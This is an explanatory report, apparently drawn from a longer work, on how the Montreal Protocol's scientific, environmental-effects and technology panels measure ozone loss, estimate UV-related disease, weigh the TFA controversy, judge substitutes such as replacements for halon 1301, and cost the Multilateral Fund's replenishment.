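For this reason, *Integrated ozone depletion as a metric for ozone recovery* (Pyle, Keeble and colleagues, 2022) argues that a delay in the return date can be an ambiguous or even useless measure of harm. It proposes using *integrated ozone depletion* instead, which adds up the ozone lost in every year after an emission. Scientists can calculate it from just the amount of gas emitted, its lifetime in the atmosphere as a whole and its lifetime in the stratosphere.

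ODP also counts harm over a gas's whole lifetime, but it compares one gas with another. Integrated ozone depletion gives the total loss from a particular emission, so it would be useful for estimating the damage done by an illegal factory. It does not show whether the loss was large over a few years or small over a century, which might matter to people living through the years of large loss.

In the SAP's 2022 assessment, Daniel and colleagues updated the ODPs but no longer compared policy scenarios by their total ODP-weighted emissions. They instead used EESC added up over time and ozone losses calculated with an atmospheric model.

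### What a treaty needs from a metric

ODP has nevertheless remained the basis of the treaty's limits on ozone-depleting substances. An official can convert a country's tonnes of each substance into a weighted total using only a table of values, without an atmospheric model. The total depends only on what that country made and traded, and a company planning a factory can work out in advance how its gases will count.

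EESC would make a poor legal limit. It depends on what every country has emitted since the 1950s, so no single government could be held responsible for it. Engel's correction also moved the mid-latitude return date by 11 years without any change in emissions, so if the treaty had required a return by 2050, a better formula could have put countries in breach.

A metric can work in law without being very accurate. The parties could give dichloromethane a single average ODP, although it would be too high for some factories and too low for others. They accepted a similar approximation when they decided to use the highest value in the range for HCFCs with uncertain ODPs.

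When the parties added HFCs to the treaty in 2016, they likewise gave each gas a fixed global warming potential, which compares its warming effect over 100 years with that of the same mass of carbon dioxide. The treaty's value for HFC-134a, a common refrigerant in cars, is 1,430. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since raised its estimate to about 1,530, but governments still use 1,430 in their accounts.

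## How the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel estimates harm from ultraviolet light

EEAP starts from SAP's projections of overhead ozone and estimates how a change in ozone affects people, plants and materials. It first calculates how much more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, giving the most weight to the most damaging wavelengths, and then estimates how much extra disease or other damage that light causes. The first step is physics that scientists can check with instruments. The estimates in the second step are much weaker because they depend heavily on how people live.

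### From ozone to dose

Ozone strongly absorbs UV-B (ultraviolet light with wavelengths from 280 to 315 nanometres) but hardly absorbs UV-A (315 to 400 nanometres). When the ozone layer thins, more UV-B therefore reaches the ground, while the amount of UV-A stays almost the same.

Some wavelengths also do more harm than others. An *action spectrum* gives the relative power of each wavelength to cause a particular effect. In the standard action spectrum for sunburn, light at 298 nanometres has a weight of 1, light at 310 a weight of about 0.07, and light at 320 less than 0.01. To get the biologically effective dose rate, scientists multiply the sunlight at each wavelength, *E*(*λ*), by its weight, *A*(*λ*), and add up the results:

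$$E_{\text{bio}}=\int E(\lambda)\,A(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

The UV Index in weather forecasts is this sum for sunburn, in watts per square metre, multiplied by 40.

The *radiation amplification factor* (RAF) shows how strongly the effective dose, *D*, responds to a change in the ozone column, *O*:

$$\frac{D_2}{D_1}=\left(\frac{O_1}{O_2}\right)^{\mathrm{RAF}}$$

For sunburn the factor is about 1.2. If a tenth of the ozone disappears, the dose is multiplied by (1/0.9)<sup>1.2</sup>, or about 1.135, an increase of 13.5 per cent. Scientists often multiply the percentage of ozone lost by 1.2 instead, which gives 12 per cent and is close enough for small losses but not for large ones. If half the ozone disappeared, this shortcut would give a 60 per cent increase in dose, while the full formula would give 130 per cent.

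Each kind of damage has its own action spectrum and therefore its own RAF. If UV-A causes most of the damage, the RAF is low and ozone loss matters little. This may be partly true of melanoma, the skin cancer that most often spreads. *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone, ultraviolet radiation* (Neale, Hylander and colleagues, 2025), EEAP's update for 2024, describes a study of 62,785 American radiologic technologists. Those exposed to more UV-A as children had a higher risk of melanoma, but childhood UV-B made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for UV-A. Sunny places have plenty of both, so their effects are hard to separate. If the finding holds, though, the treaty has prevented fewer melanomas than a calculation based on sunburn would suggest.

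Clouds, snow and air pollution also affect how much ultraviolet light people receive. In one set of projections that Neale and colleagues review, cleaner air raises the UV Index by 1.5 to 3.5 by the end of the century in parts of China, India, the Middle East and the United States. Ozone recovery lowers it by up to 1.5 over Antarctica in December. In some heavily populated regions, air pollution policy could therefore affect ultraviolet levels more than the rest of the ozone recovery does. The panel does not expect those levels to exceed those of the 1950s.

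Measurements support the first part of the chain. In 2019 Richard McKenzie and colleagues reported that the highest daily UV Index at several clean-air sites had stayed roughly constant for about twenty years. Models of a world without the treaty had it rising by about 20 per cent at mid-latitudes over a similar period. Good measurements began only in the early 1990s, so they cannot confirm the increase that scientists infer for the 1980s.

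### From dose to disease

The *biological amplification factor* (BAF) is the percentage increase in a disease for each 1 per cent increase in dose. Epidemiologists estimate it largely by comparing similar people in sunnier and less sunny places. Neale and colleagues use a BAF of 0.6 for skin cancer deaths. For a 10 per cent ozone loss, they calculate:

$$10\%\times1.2\times0.6=7.2\%$$

They apply this to the 113,000 deaths a year they attribute to skin cancer caused by ultraviolet light, which gives about 8,100 more deaths a year. The full formula would give an increase of 7.9 per cent, or about 8,900 deaths.

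Non-melanoma skin cancers, which are common but seldom fatal, are more sensitive to dose. In its 1991 assessment, EEAP estimated that a lasting 10 per cent ozone loss would increase cases of these cancers by 26 per cent, or about 300,000 a year worldwide.

Cataract estimates work the same way. A 1988 study of 838 fishermen on Chesapeake Bay, in the eastern United States, found that doubling a man's lifetime UV-B exposure raised his risk of cortical cataract, which starts at the edge of the lens, by 60 per cent. That implies a BAF of about 0.7. The study found no such link for nuclear cataract, which forms in the centre of the lens, so applying the factor to all cataracts would overstate the harm.

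EEAP recently used the skin cancer formula to check a claim that losing some stratospheric ozone might save lives. UV-B helps destroy ozone at ground level, where breathing it damages people's lungs. Moch and colleagues had modelled aerosol injection and estimated that the extra UV-B would prevent 67,000 deaths a year from ground-level ozone, while causing 950 from skin cancer and 6,400 from fine particles. Neale and colleagues put the deaths prevented at only 2,000 to 10,600 and the skin cancer deaths at 8,100, and concluded that the net effect was harmful. That conclusion depends on the 6,400 particle deaths, a figure they call highly uncertain, because without it their ranges allow a small net benefit.

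### Why cancer records cannot settle the question

Changes in behaviour can easily hide the effect of ozone on skin cancer rates. Neale and colleagues describe a comparison of two skin cancers in seven populations at mid to high latitudes, including Denmark, Scotland and Tasmania. Squamous cell carcinoma depends mainly on total lifetime exposure, and melanoma more on childhood exposure and occasional intense sun. Between 1989 and 2020, squamous cell carcinoma increased faster than melanoma, especially among women. A change in sunlight would have affected both sexes, so changes in time outdoors, sun protection and sunbed use are more likely explanations.

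Weather also affects how much time people spend outdoors. A Canadian study found 26 per cent more melanoma for each 1.5°C increase in a region's average temperature. That is more than three times the increase in deaths that the panel calculates for a 10 per cent ozone loss. The two figures measure different things, and warmer regions differ in other ways, but the study suggests that time outdoors could have a large effect.

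Cancers can also take decades to develop. People now being treated may have the disease because of sunburns in the 1970s, and most of the benefit of today's ozone protection will come much later. Older people get more skin cancer, so an ageing population has more cases even if sunlight and behaviour stay the same. Researchers can adjust past rates for age, but they still need a population forecast to predict the number of cases.

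People with lightly pigmented skin face most of the cancer risk, so a dose-response figure from Norway cannot simply be applied to Nigeria. Migration also changes a country's average risk by changing its mix of skin types. In Australia, melanoma has declined among people under 30. Migration explains only part of that decline, which also occurred among young people of European origin.

Comparing two scenarios with the same people and behaviour avoids some of these problems but not all of them, because the formula multiplies the existing number of cases. If people start covering up, there will be fewer cancers for ozone protection to prevent.

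### Worlds without the treaty

Scientists call such a comparison a *world avoided* study when one scenario has no Montreal Protocol. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made an early forecast of this kind in 1987, before EEAP existed. The agency projected more than 150 million additional skin cancers among Americans then alive or born by 2075.

In 1996 Harry Slaper and colleagues projected skin cancer incidence under three scenarios. They estimated emissions, converted these to ozone loss and ultraviolet dose, and then calculated the added cancer risk, allowing for the long delay between exposure and cancer. Without controls, incidence would quadruple by 2100. Under the original 1987 treaty it would still double. Under the Copenhagen controls, the increase would peak at almost 10 per cent around 2060, about sixty years after ozone reached its lowest point. By this estimate, the original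 treaty would prevent about two-thirds of the increase expected by 2100, and the Copenhagen controls would prevent most of the rest.

Arjan van Dijk and colleagues (2013) combined a global chemistry-climate model with a skin cancer model. Paul Young and colleagues (2021) studied plants, which absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, by combining models of ozone, climate, ultraviolet damage to plants and the carbon cycle.

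| Study | Growth in CFCs and similar gases without controls | Result without the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, 1987 | About 2.5% a year until 2050, then none | Over 150 million more skin cancers and 18 million more cataracts in the United States |
| Slaper and colleagues, 1996 | About 3% a year | Four times the skin cancer incidence by 2100 |
| Van Dijk and colleagues, 2013 | About 3% a year | Two million more skin cancers a year worldwide by 2030 |
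| Young and colleagues, 2021 | About 3% a year | 325–690 billion tonnes less carbon in plants and soils by 2080–2099 |

The EPA later estimated that the treaty, with its amendments, would prevent 443 million skin cancers, 2.3 million skin cancer deaths and 63 million cataracts among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. These totals are large partly because the EPA covered more than two centuries of births and assumed that, without the treaty, nobody would ever restrict the gases.

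That assumption becomes less believable the further ahead a study projects, so van Dijk's estimate for 2030 is more believable than any figure for 2100. With growth of 3 per cent a year, emissions would be about 3.6 times their 1987 level in 2030 and 28 times in 2100. In a 2009 simulation by Newman and colleagues, which used the same growth rate, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Governments would surely have acted before then even without the treaty, and the United States had already banned most CFC aerosols in 1978.

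Another weakness of Young's result is that the models extrapolate to enormous increases in ultraviolet light from experiments that mostly exposed plants to modest ones. Young's team calculated that the lost carbon would add 0.5 to 1.0°C to the warming from the CFCs themselves. Much of that spread comes from the range of plant sensitivities they tried.

### A wider remit

Studies like Young's helped draw EEAP into climate questions. Neale and colleagues report models in which uncontrolled ozone-depleting gases add 2.3°C to global warming over this century, and up to 12°C in parts of the Arctic. Ozone loss would also have shifted winds and rainfall. The panel now also looks at how climate change affects exposure to sunlight, such as when melting sea ice exposes plankton to more of it.

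EEAP came to cover plastics because ultraviolet light makes them brittle and breaks them into tiny particles. Its 2023 update, *Plastics in the environment in the context of UV radiation, climate change* by Jansen, Andrady and colleagues, is devoted to them. In laboratory tests that Neale and colleagues describe, grinding up plastic for recycling released 120 to 180 per cent more small particles if the plastic had first been exposed to ultraviolet light. But scientists have too little data on how the damage varies with UV-B dose to estimate how much plastic pollution the treaty has prevented.

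The panel publishes these updates in a scientific journal. *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate* (Barnes, Robson and colleagues, 2022) is the update for 2021. The 2024 update came out in March 2025 and has 47 authors. The panel also publishes its full assessments there, each as a series of papers. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* (Bernhard, Bais and colleagues, 2023) is the first paper in the 2022 series and describes the changes in ozone and ultraviolet light that the other papers build on.

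The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel's *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate* (2025), a presentation to the parties, describes the full assessment of ten chapters that the panel planned for 2026. Panel members review two drafts among themselves before outside reviewers see the third. Those reviewers would have about a month, and the panel would then discuss the text with invited reviewers over two days in September. The presentation also covered rockets, supersonic aircraft and nuclear war. After a regional nuclear war, the UV Index in the tropics could exceed 35; a value of 11 already counts as extreme.

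### Trifluoroacetic acid

The most disputed part of EEAP's work concerns trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which forms when some HFCs, HCFCs and their newer replacements break down in the air. Some pesticides and medicines also produce it. TFA dissolves in rain, and almost nothing in nature destroys it. Between 7 and 20 per cent of the molecules of HFC-134a, a refrigerant, become TFA. This takes many years, so the acid spreads around the world. HFO-1234yf, which replaced HFC-134a in many car air conditioners, turns entirely into TFA within weeks, so more of the acid falls near where people use the gas.

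Neale and colleagues judge the risk to people and ecosystems to be "de minimis", or negligible, at current concentrations. They found that the highest doses with no observed effect on laboratory animals were more than 100 times the amounts in water.

They also doubt that refrigerants supply most of the TFA in the Rhine. The river carried about 93 tonnes in 2023, or 500 grams for each square kilometre of its basin. HFC-134a would account for only 20 to 60 of those 500 grams. If HFO-1234yf were a major source, the amount should have risen after 2017, when European rules brought it into wide use in cars. The measured amount rose by 2.8 tonnes a year up to 2023, plus or minus 3.2, which is not statistically significant. But the upper end of that range would add 36 tonnes to the annual amount over six years, so the data do not rule out a substantial contribution. More recent modelling in *TFA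 Generation and Deposition over Europe May Currently See a Greater Influence* (2026) suggests that HFO-1234yf may now produce more of Europe's TFA than HFC-134a does.

In *The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA)* (2024), Arp, Gredelj and colleagues reject the panel's conclusion. They reviewed 43 studies and found that TFA concentrations in rain, rivers, soil and plants were more than ten times as high after 2010 as before. They argue that governments should cut emissions before scientists know exactly what harm TFA does, because nobody can remove it from the environment on a large scale. They also object that the panel relied on short tests and paid too little attention to land plants, which take up TFA readily.

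Much of the disagreement is about how large a safety margin to use. One group of researchers started with the results for algae, the most sensitive water organisms tested. They divided a concentration of TFA that had no observed effect, 120 micrograms per litre, by 1,000 to get a safe level of 0.12. Companies registering TFA in the European Union used a different result and a much smaller safety factor to get 560. The Rhine contains about 1.25 micrograms per litre, which is about ten times the first limit and far below the second.

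Arp and colleagues are less convincing on soil. They say background levels are already close to 0.83 milligrams per kilogram, the highest level with no observed effect on crops. Some soils near chemical factories exceed that threshold, but in the Chinese soils that Neale and colleagues cite, sampled mostly near oil refineries, the highest level was about a fiftieth of it.

The two groups also disagree about natural sources. EEAP argues that the oceans held far more TFA around 2000 than industry could have produced. That calculation assumes a uniform concentration of 200 nanograms per litre throughout the oceans, although some samples had as little as 28. Arp and colleagues consider the idea of natural sources discredited. Danish groundwater from before 1960 contains no detectable TFA, which is evidence against a natural source on land but has little bearing on the deep sea.

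European regulators have since become more cautious. In June 2026 the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee recommended classifying TFA as presumed to harm unborn children. The committee was unanimous, according to *RAC-77* (2026), a notice from ISPRA, Italy's environmental research institute. Germany had based its classification proposal partly on a study of pregnant rabbits. EEAP's 2024 update had set aside what appears to be the same study because the study did not identify a dose without effects.

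In July the European Food Safety Authority lowered its acceptable daily intake for trifluoroacetic acid to 0.014 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. *Scientific Report on consumer health‐based guidance values for trifluoroacetic acid* (Cavelier, Coja and colleagues, 2026) based the limit on changes in thyroid hormones in rats and applied an extra safety factor because long-term tests were missing. The new limit is about a third of the old one when both are expressed as the acid.

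It still leaves a wide margin for drinking water. A 60-kilogram adult could take in 840 micrograms a day, while two litres of water at the Rhine's concentration would contain 2.5 micrograms. Food adds to this intake, especially plants grown in contaminated soil. The panel's conclusion about present risk from water therefore looks sound, but it does not address Arp's argument about irreversible accumulation. The 2026 assessment is due to cover the risk from projected increases in the gases that produce TFA.

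### Reasons to act, but seldom the terms

Estimates of skin cancer gave governments a reason to care about the ozone layer. They also supported the economics panel's judgement in 1989 that the benefits of protecting it far outweighed the costs. But delegates could not use them to decide whether to end CFC production in 1996 or 1997. In EEAP's formulas any ozone loss adds some harm, so they contain no safe level from which to derive a limit. SAP could show how much each control would speed recovery, and TEAP could say when industry could comply. Those findings were much closer to the numbers the parties had to negotiate. The parties also send TEAP many more requests between full assessments than they send EEAP.

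Estimates of harm have not yet persuaded the parties to limit nitrous oxide. In November 2025 the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel told the parties that strong cuts in the gas could avoid a 2 to 10 per cent increase in skin cancers by 2080–2090, depending on latitude.

A finding that TFA poses a serious risk would make some substitutes for HFCs less acceptable, which could give EEAP more influence over the terms of controls. In 2025 TEAP cited the "de minimis" conclusion in its progress report. Delegates from the European Union and Norway responded by urging precaution, the trade publication Natural Refrigerants reported in *The EU, Norway Urge Precautionary Approach to TFA at 47th OEWG*. When the European Union questioned TEAP about fluorinated chemicals in July 2026, the panel said it was working with EEAP and SAP on TFA and considering all the evidence on TFA's toxicity, according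 to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

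## How the technology panel judges whether a substitute is feasible

TEAP leaves most judgements about substitutes to its technical options committees. According to UNEP's 1989 synthesis, the experts called a cut in a chemical *technically feasible* if users could replace it "without substantially affecting properties, performance and reliability" of their goods and services. The definition excluded cost because a separate panel dealt with economics. Since the two panels merged, the committees have also had to consider it.

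### How a committee works

A committee first divides its sector into uses narrow enough to assess individually. The refrigeration committee, for instance, looks separately at supermarket cabinets, refrigerated lorries and car air conditioning. For each use, members list the alternatives, including methods that need no similar chemical. They then compare performance, safety, cost and availability, and estimate how long users would need to convert.

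An alternative can do well on most of these tests and still be unsuitable for a particular use. Ammonia works well in large industrial refrigeration plants, but it is toxic, which limits its use in crowded buildings. Hydrocarbons are flammable, and carbon dioxide needs equipment that can withstand high pressure.

Availability can also differ between countries. Inert gases can replace halons in many buildings, but they need more cylinders and so take up more space. TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) explains that filling the cylinders to 300 bar instead of 150 halves the number needed. Filling stations in Egypt can generally fill cylinders to only 150 bar, so a system that fits into a building elsewhere may be too bulky there.

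The parties' guideline is about 20 members per committee. In 2026 the foams committee had 19, while the refrigeration committee had about 40. Most committees meet in person once a year for four or five days and online about once a month.

TEAP reviews each committee's agreed report. Under the terms of reference in UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*, it may make only editorial or factual corrections, and only if the committee's co-chairs agree. It can also attach its own comments, so if it thinks a committee has been too optimistic about a substitute, the parties can read both the committee's judgement and TEAP's objection. This check is weakened because the committees' co-chairs also sit on TEAP, where they held 12 of the 21 seats in 2026.

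### The 1989 findings

The panel based its first report, UNEP's *Technical Progress on Protecting the Ozone Layer* (1989), mainly on the work of the five committees it had at the time. It combined separate findings for each sector to estimate that the world could cut CFC use by at least 95 per cent by 2000.

| Sector | Share of world CFC use | What the experts considered feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 25% | CFC-free designs for many new products at once; up to 15–20 years to upgrade or replace existing equipment |
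| Foams | 25% | Cut of 60–70% by 1993 and at least 95% by 1995 |
| Solvents | 16% | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Aerosols, sterilants and other uses | About a third | Immediate end to most aerosol use; end to sterilant use by 1995 in developed countries |

Refrigeration was the hardest part. If foam makers still used 5 per cent of their former amount in 2000, this would be just over 1 per cent of the original world total. To keep the total below 5 per cent, refrigeration could then use no more than about 15 per cent of its former amount. New refrigerators in developing countries might need almost half of that allowance. The experts also assumed that owners would recycle 60 per cent of the CFCs in existing refrigeration equipment.

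The forecast also depended on chemicals that were not yet on the market. The chemical industry expected HCFCs to take up to 30 per cent of the CFC market by 2000, and HFCs another 10 per cent. Other products and processes would replace the remaining 60 per cent. Toxicity tests on the new chemicals would take at least three more years.

This was far more optimistic than studies from about a decade earlier. Parson describes two of them in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Both drew on industry surveys and interviews. The Rand Corporation, an American research institute, concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 per cent at any price, and the National Academy of Sciences put the limit at 50 per cent. These conclusions supported the industry's position that cuts would be difficult, costly and dangerous.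 According to Parson, people who wanted deeper cuts lacked the technical authority to answer the industry.

The figures are not directly comparable because the United States had already banned most CFC aerosols, which were among the easiest uses to replace, while the 1989 estimate covered aerosols worldwide. But even without aerosols, sterilants and the other small uses, the 1989 findings imply a cut of about 92 per cent. Industry's position had also changed by then. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in 1988 to give up CFCs, so the panel was no longer contradicting it.

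### How the forecasts turned out

Developed countries ended nearly all CFC consumption in 1996, four years before the panel's date of 2000. World consumption fell more slowly, by 90 per cent from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 in 2001. The remaining consumption is poor evidence that the panel was wrong, because the panel had estimated what was technically possible and the treaty allowed developing countries to use CFCs until 2010.

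The panel was too cautious about how soon halons could be phased out. No chemical could match them in 1989, so most of the experts based their phase-out date of 2005 on sprinklers, carbon dioxide, better fire detection and safer building design. Developed countries stopped producing halons in 1994, eleven years earlier.

The fire suppression committee made a similar mistake about HFCs. In 2018 it expected the first 10 per cent cut in HFC production to have little effect on fire protection. By 2022 it had found that limits in developed countries were raising prices and reducing supply more than it had anticipated. The committee understood its own sector but had not foreseen how quotas would change what manufacturers chose to make. Governments usually set HFC quotas by warming effect, which is particularly strong for the gases in fire extinguishers, so manufacturers can sell more gas under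 the same quota by making refrigerants with a weaker effect.

### Cleaning circuit boards without CFCs

After soldering circuit boards, electronics manufacturers used CFC-113 to remove leftover *flux*, a substance that helps solder stick. The 1989 solvents committee found no single replacement but many partial ones, including water, alcohols and terpenes (solvents from plants such as citrus fruit). Some manufacturers could also change the soldering process so that boards needed no cleaning. Few of these options required HCFCs, so most users did not have to wait for new chemicals.

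Manufacturers did use a mixture of these methods. Some switched to water-based cleaning, and others adopted fluxes that left too little residue to need cleaning. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, had stopped using CFC-113 by early 1992. It spent about $1 million on the change and saved about $4 million in solvent and waste disposal costs.

One of the main obstacles was that American military contracts set cleaning requirements that in practice favoured CFC-113, and many civilian manufacturers followed the same standards. Officials, military engineers and companies tested the alternatives against CFC-113, and the military then began to accept those that cleaned equally well. Stephen Andersen, who chaired the solvents committee, helped to organise this work.

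### Halon 1301 in aircraft

Aircraft manufacturers have had much more trouble replacing halon 1301, a gas they still rely on to protect engines and cargo holds from fire. A system in a cargo hold has to keep a fire under control until the plane can land, without adding too much weight.

The only candidate for cargo holds is an equal mixture of carbon dioxide and a compound called 2-BTP. As of TEAP's May 2026 report, no aircraft manufacturer or aviation authority had approved it for this use. The fire suppression committee expects no other new gas to reach the market for at least ten years.

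Manufacturers are also reluctant to commit to 2-BTP because some broad definitions of PFAS include it. In March 2026 a committee of the European Chemicals Agency published a draft opinion on restricting PFAS. The committee recommended a 12-year exemption for 2-BTP in hand-held extinguishers on aircraft, but none for the mixture in cargo holds. Twelve years is a short time in aviation, where a new aircraft type can take more than ten years to design and approve, stay in production for over twenty and remain in service for another thirty. TEAP therefore estimates that a manufacturer choosing a gas today may need supplies for more than 60 years.

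Developing countries stopped producing halons in 2010, so airlines now depend on gas from existing equipment and reserves. To estimate when this supply will run out, the fire suppression committee lists how much halon 1301 each type of user holds and how much of it could become available to others. It chooses leakage rates for most types of user and adjusts the remaining rates until total leakage matches its own estimate of world emissions from 2015 to 2024. It then calculates how long the available gas will last.

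In 2026 the committee ran 20 versions of this calculation, which gave dates from 2030 to 2042. It rejected several as implausible, including one in which aircraft systems lost 19 per cent of their gas every year. This left a range of 2031 to 2039, the estimate it gave delegates in July.

| Year of estimate | World stock of halon 1301 (tonnes) | Available to other users (tonnes) | Estimated run-out |
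|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42,000 | 15,500 | 2036–2056 |
| 2018 | 37,750 | 12,500 | 2032–2054 |
| 2022 | 34,310 | 7,620 | 2030–2049 |
| 2026 | About 31,000 | 4,170–8,592 | 2031–2039 |

The middle of the range was 31 years away in 2015 and nine years away in 2026. The available stock shrinks faster than the total because users such as airlines and oil companies refill their systems from it after a leak, a fire or a false alarm. Old ships have also supplied less than expected. A 2015 study estimated that shipbreaking could yield 200 to 300 tonnes a year, but Bangladesh and India reported 22 tonnes over three years. Owners often remove the cylinders before selling a ship for scrap, and thieves take others.

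The committee may be overestimating leakage. Its model covers only fire protection, and it says that its emissions estimates agree well with measurements of halon 1301 in the atmosphere. But it also believes that a significant part of the measured emissions comes from chemical plants that make halon 1301 or use it as a raw material. If so, fire systems must be leaking less than the model assumes, and the gas could last longer. The committee also counts none of Japan's stock as available, although Japan holds more than half of the world's total.

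Even so, aircraft now in production will need halon 1301 for at least another 50 years, well beyond the latest date in the table. Aviation representatives told the committee that they intend to seek an exemption for new halon production, which would partly reverse the phase-out.

### Did the committees help to solve the problems?

Parson argues that the committees advanced the phase-outs by solving technical problems as well as describing existing solutions. Experts from different companies could compare what they had tried, identify what still prevented a switch and take working methods back to their employers. A cut that looked impossible to one company could become practical once its engineers learned how another had made it. Parson calls the result "a powerful example of effective assessment of technological options".

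The solvents case fits this account well, because the committee's chairman helped to remove the obstacle posed by military contracts when the committee could have just reported it. The fire suppression committee also says it helped set up halon banks, which collect and recycle gas from old equipment so that remaining users don't need new production. This claim is plausible, but the committee made it while arguing against a reduction in its own membership.

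Solvents, however, are an unusually favourable case. Companies had many alternatives, could test them quickly on a production line and often saved money, while aircraft manufacturers had few alternatives, long approval procedures and a stock of halon that made the problem less urgent. More than thirty years of expert meetings have not produced a replacement for halon in cargo holds, and neither has a deadline. With the committee's help, the International Civil Aviation Organization had barred halon 1301 from the cargo holds of new aircraft designs after 2024, but in 2025 its assembly called for a revised date because no accepted replacement was ready.

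Regulation also explains some of the progress that Parson credits to the committees. Britain halved its CFC consumption between 1986 and 1989, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, *HC Deb 05 June 1990 vol 173 cc433-4W*, 1990). Nearly all of that cut must have come before the committees first reported.

Methyl bromide offers a better comparison, because the same committee studies both regulated and exempt uses of the gas. Governments have phased out about 62,000 tonnes of regulated use. Quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which the treaty exempts, still consume about 8,000 tonnes a year. The committee has found feasible alternatives for about 35 per cent of the exempt uses, but many of those uses continue. The two groups are not identical, because some quarantine treatments are hard to replace, but the committee's advice has clearly achieved much less where the treaty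 sets no limit.

The committees still mattered, because governments were more willing to set strict limits after experts had told them that industry could comply. UNEP also pointed out that, except in some foam products, CFCs and halons made up only a small part of the price consumers paid. But the committees' forecasts are hard to judge by their results, because they can help bring those results about. If a committee says that a 95 per cent cut is feasible, governments may require it, and companies then invest in achieving it.

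Governments set earlier dates for ending halon production than the panel had first thought feasible, and developed countries met them. The committees were probably judging what industry could do under fairly modest pressure, and stricter laws achieved more. A self-fulfilling forecast can still be useful to a government that wants to end the use of a chemical, but it is weak evidence that the committees could have predicted the same changes without any controls.

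### Reorganising the committees

The five original committees covered refrigeration, foams, solvents, halons, and a mixed group of aerosols, sterilants and other uses. The parties added one for methyl bromide in 1993. As users gave up CFC solvents and aerosols, TEAP moved the remaining work on them into committees for chemicals and medical uses. The medical committee then had less to do as manufacturers stopped using CFCs in inhalers, and in 2015 the parties decided to merge it with the chemicals committee. The halons committee became the Fire Suppression committee, which also covers HCFCs and HFCs.

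The merged Medical and Chemicals committee grew to 39 members, almost twice the guideline. Its work includes inhalers, chemicals used as industrial raw materials, and the destruction of unwanted gases. In 2024, companies produced or imported nearly 1.95 million tonnes of ozone-depleting substances for use as raw materials. The committee already worked in two groups, and TEAP proposed making them formal subcommittees, one for aerosols and medical uses and the other for chemicals. It also proposed adding a fourth co-chair to share the management. TEAP preferred this to splitting the committee completely because both groups needed some of the same experts.

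The parties postponed a decision on the committees in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). TEAP then consulted the committees again, and none recommended closing itself. When the United States questioned TEAP in July 2026, it acknowledged that asking committees about their own future might have biased the answers, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported.

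The Ozone Secretariat announced that the parties agreed to restructure the Medical and Chemicals committee in November 2026. The foams and methyl bromide committees now have to report only every two years and have less to do than before. For example, China allocated no quota in 2026 for producing HCFC-141b, an important foam-making gas, and the last request for a methyl bromide exemption came in 2025.

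## Task forces and the questions parties put to the panels

Parties often want an answer within months to a question that involves several of TEAP's standing committees, such as how much compliance will cost developing countries. TEAP then sets up a task force.

The Meeting of the Parties first adopts a decision with *terms of reference*, which state the question and often the method. TEAP then assembles a team from its own members, its committees and outside experts. Delegates question the team at the Open-ended Working Group in the middle of the following year and ask for more calculations. The team puts these in a supplementary report, and the parties decide at their next yearly meeting.

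### Commissioning the 2027–2029 estimate

Before each replenishment of the Multilateral Fund, the parties commission a study of how much money it will need. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) reprints the terms of reference that the parties adopted for the latest study in Nairobi in November 2025. They told the task force carrying out the study to work out the cost of meeting the treaty's limits, independently of the Fund's business plan. For factory conversions, it had to use the cost of past projects and not only the maximum rates set by the Executive Committee, the 14-member body that runs the Fund. It also had to consider countries that use very little of the controlled chemicals, give provisional figures up to 2035 and publish its calculations.

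Governments bargained over these terms because each one could raise or lower the result. According to EIA, a campaign group that follows the talks, the United States said repeatedly that the previous replenishment had been too high and that the Executive Committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of the money. Under the compromise, the study covered everything the parties had agreed to fund, including work beyond strict compliance.

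The task force had 19 people, including one consulting expert. Suely Carvalho of Brazil and Bella Maranion of the United States led it. Some members consulted the Executive Committee in December, the task force met in Montreal in February, and TEAP reviewed the draft in April. The parties received the report in May, six months after asking for it.

### How the task force built its estimate

| Part of the estimate, 2027–2029 | Low | High |
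|---|---|---|
| Ending HCFC use | $451 million | $573 million |
| Reducing HFCs | $702 million | $1,053 million |
| National ozone offices and the Fund's running costs | $129 million | $129 million |
| Total | $1,282 million | $1,755 million |

For HCFCs, the task force started with the consumption that countries still had to eliminate and multiplied it by a cost per kilogram. It used average costs from past projects in manufacturing for the low figure and the Fund's guideline rates for the high figure. The task force took 15 per cent off the manufacturing costs because the Fund does not pay for the foreign-owned share of a factory.

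The task force could not base its HFC estimate on average past costs, because countries had only just begun their HFC projects and there was too little data. It used the guideline rates throughout, and made a second version with the higher rates for small and medium-sized firms. This gave an estimated cost of about $2.3 billion to $2.5 billion for reducing HFC consumption over the nine years to 2035. The task force then divided that sum among three funding periods in two ways, one with larger payments at the start and one more gradual.

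The lowest and highest totals differ by $473 million, and $268 million of that comes from the choice between the two payment schedules, which was up to the delegates. The nine-year cost is the same on either schedule. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that many delegates thought the range too wide.

### What donors and recipients disputed

Donors mainly objected that the task force had measured cuts from the treaty's baseline instead of from actual use. A developing country's HFC baseline is its average HFC consumption in a set of recent years plus 65 per cent of its HCFC baseline, all weighted by warming effect. Suppose a country steadily uses 100 units of HFCs and its HCFC baseline was also 100. Its HFC baseline is 165, and after the first 10 per cent cut it may still use 148.5. It could comply without cutting its use, yet the task force's method would count 16.5 units of reductions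 for the Fund to pay for.

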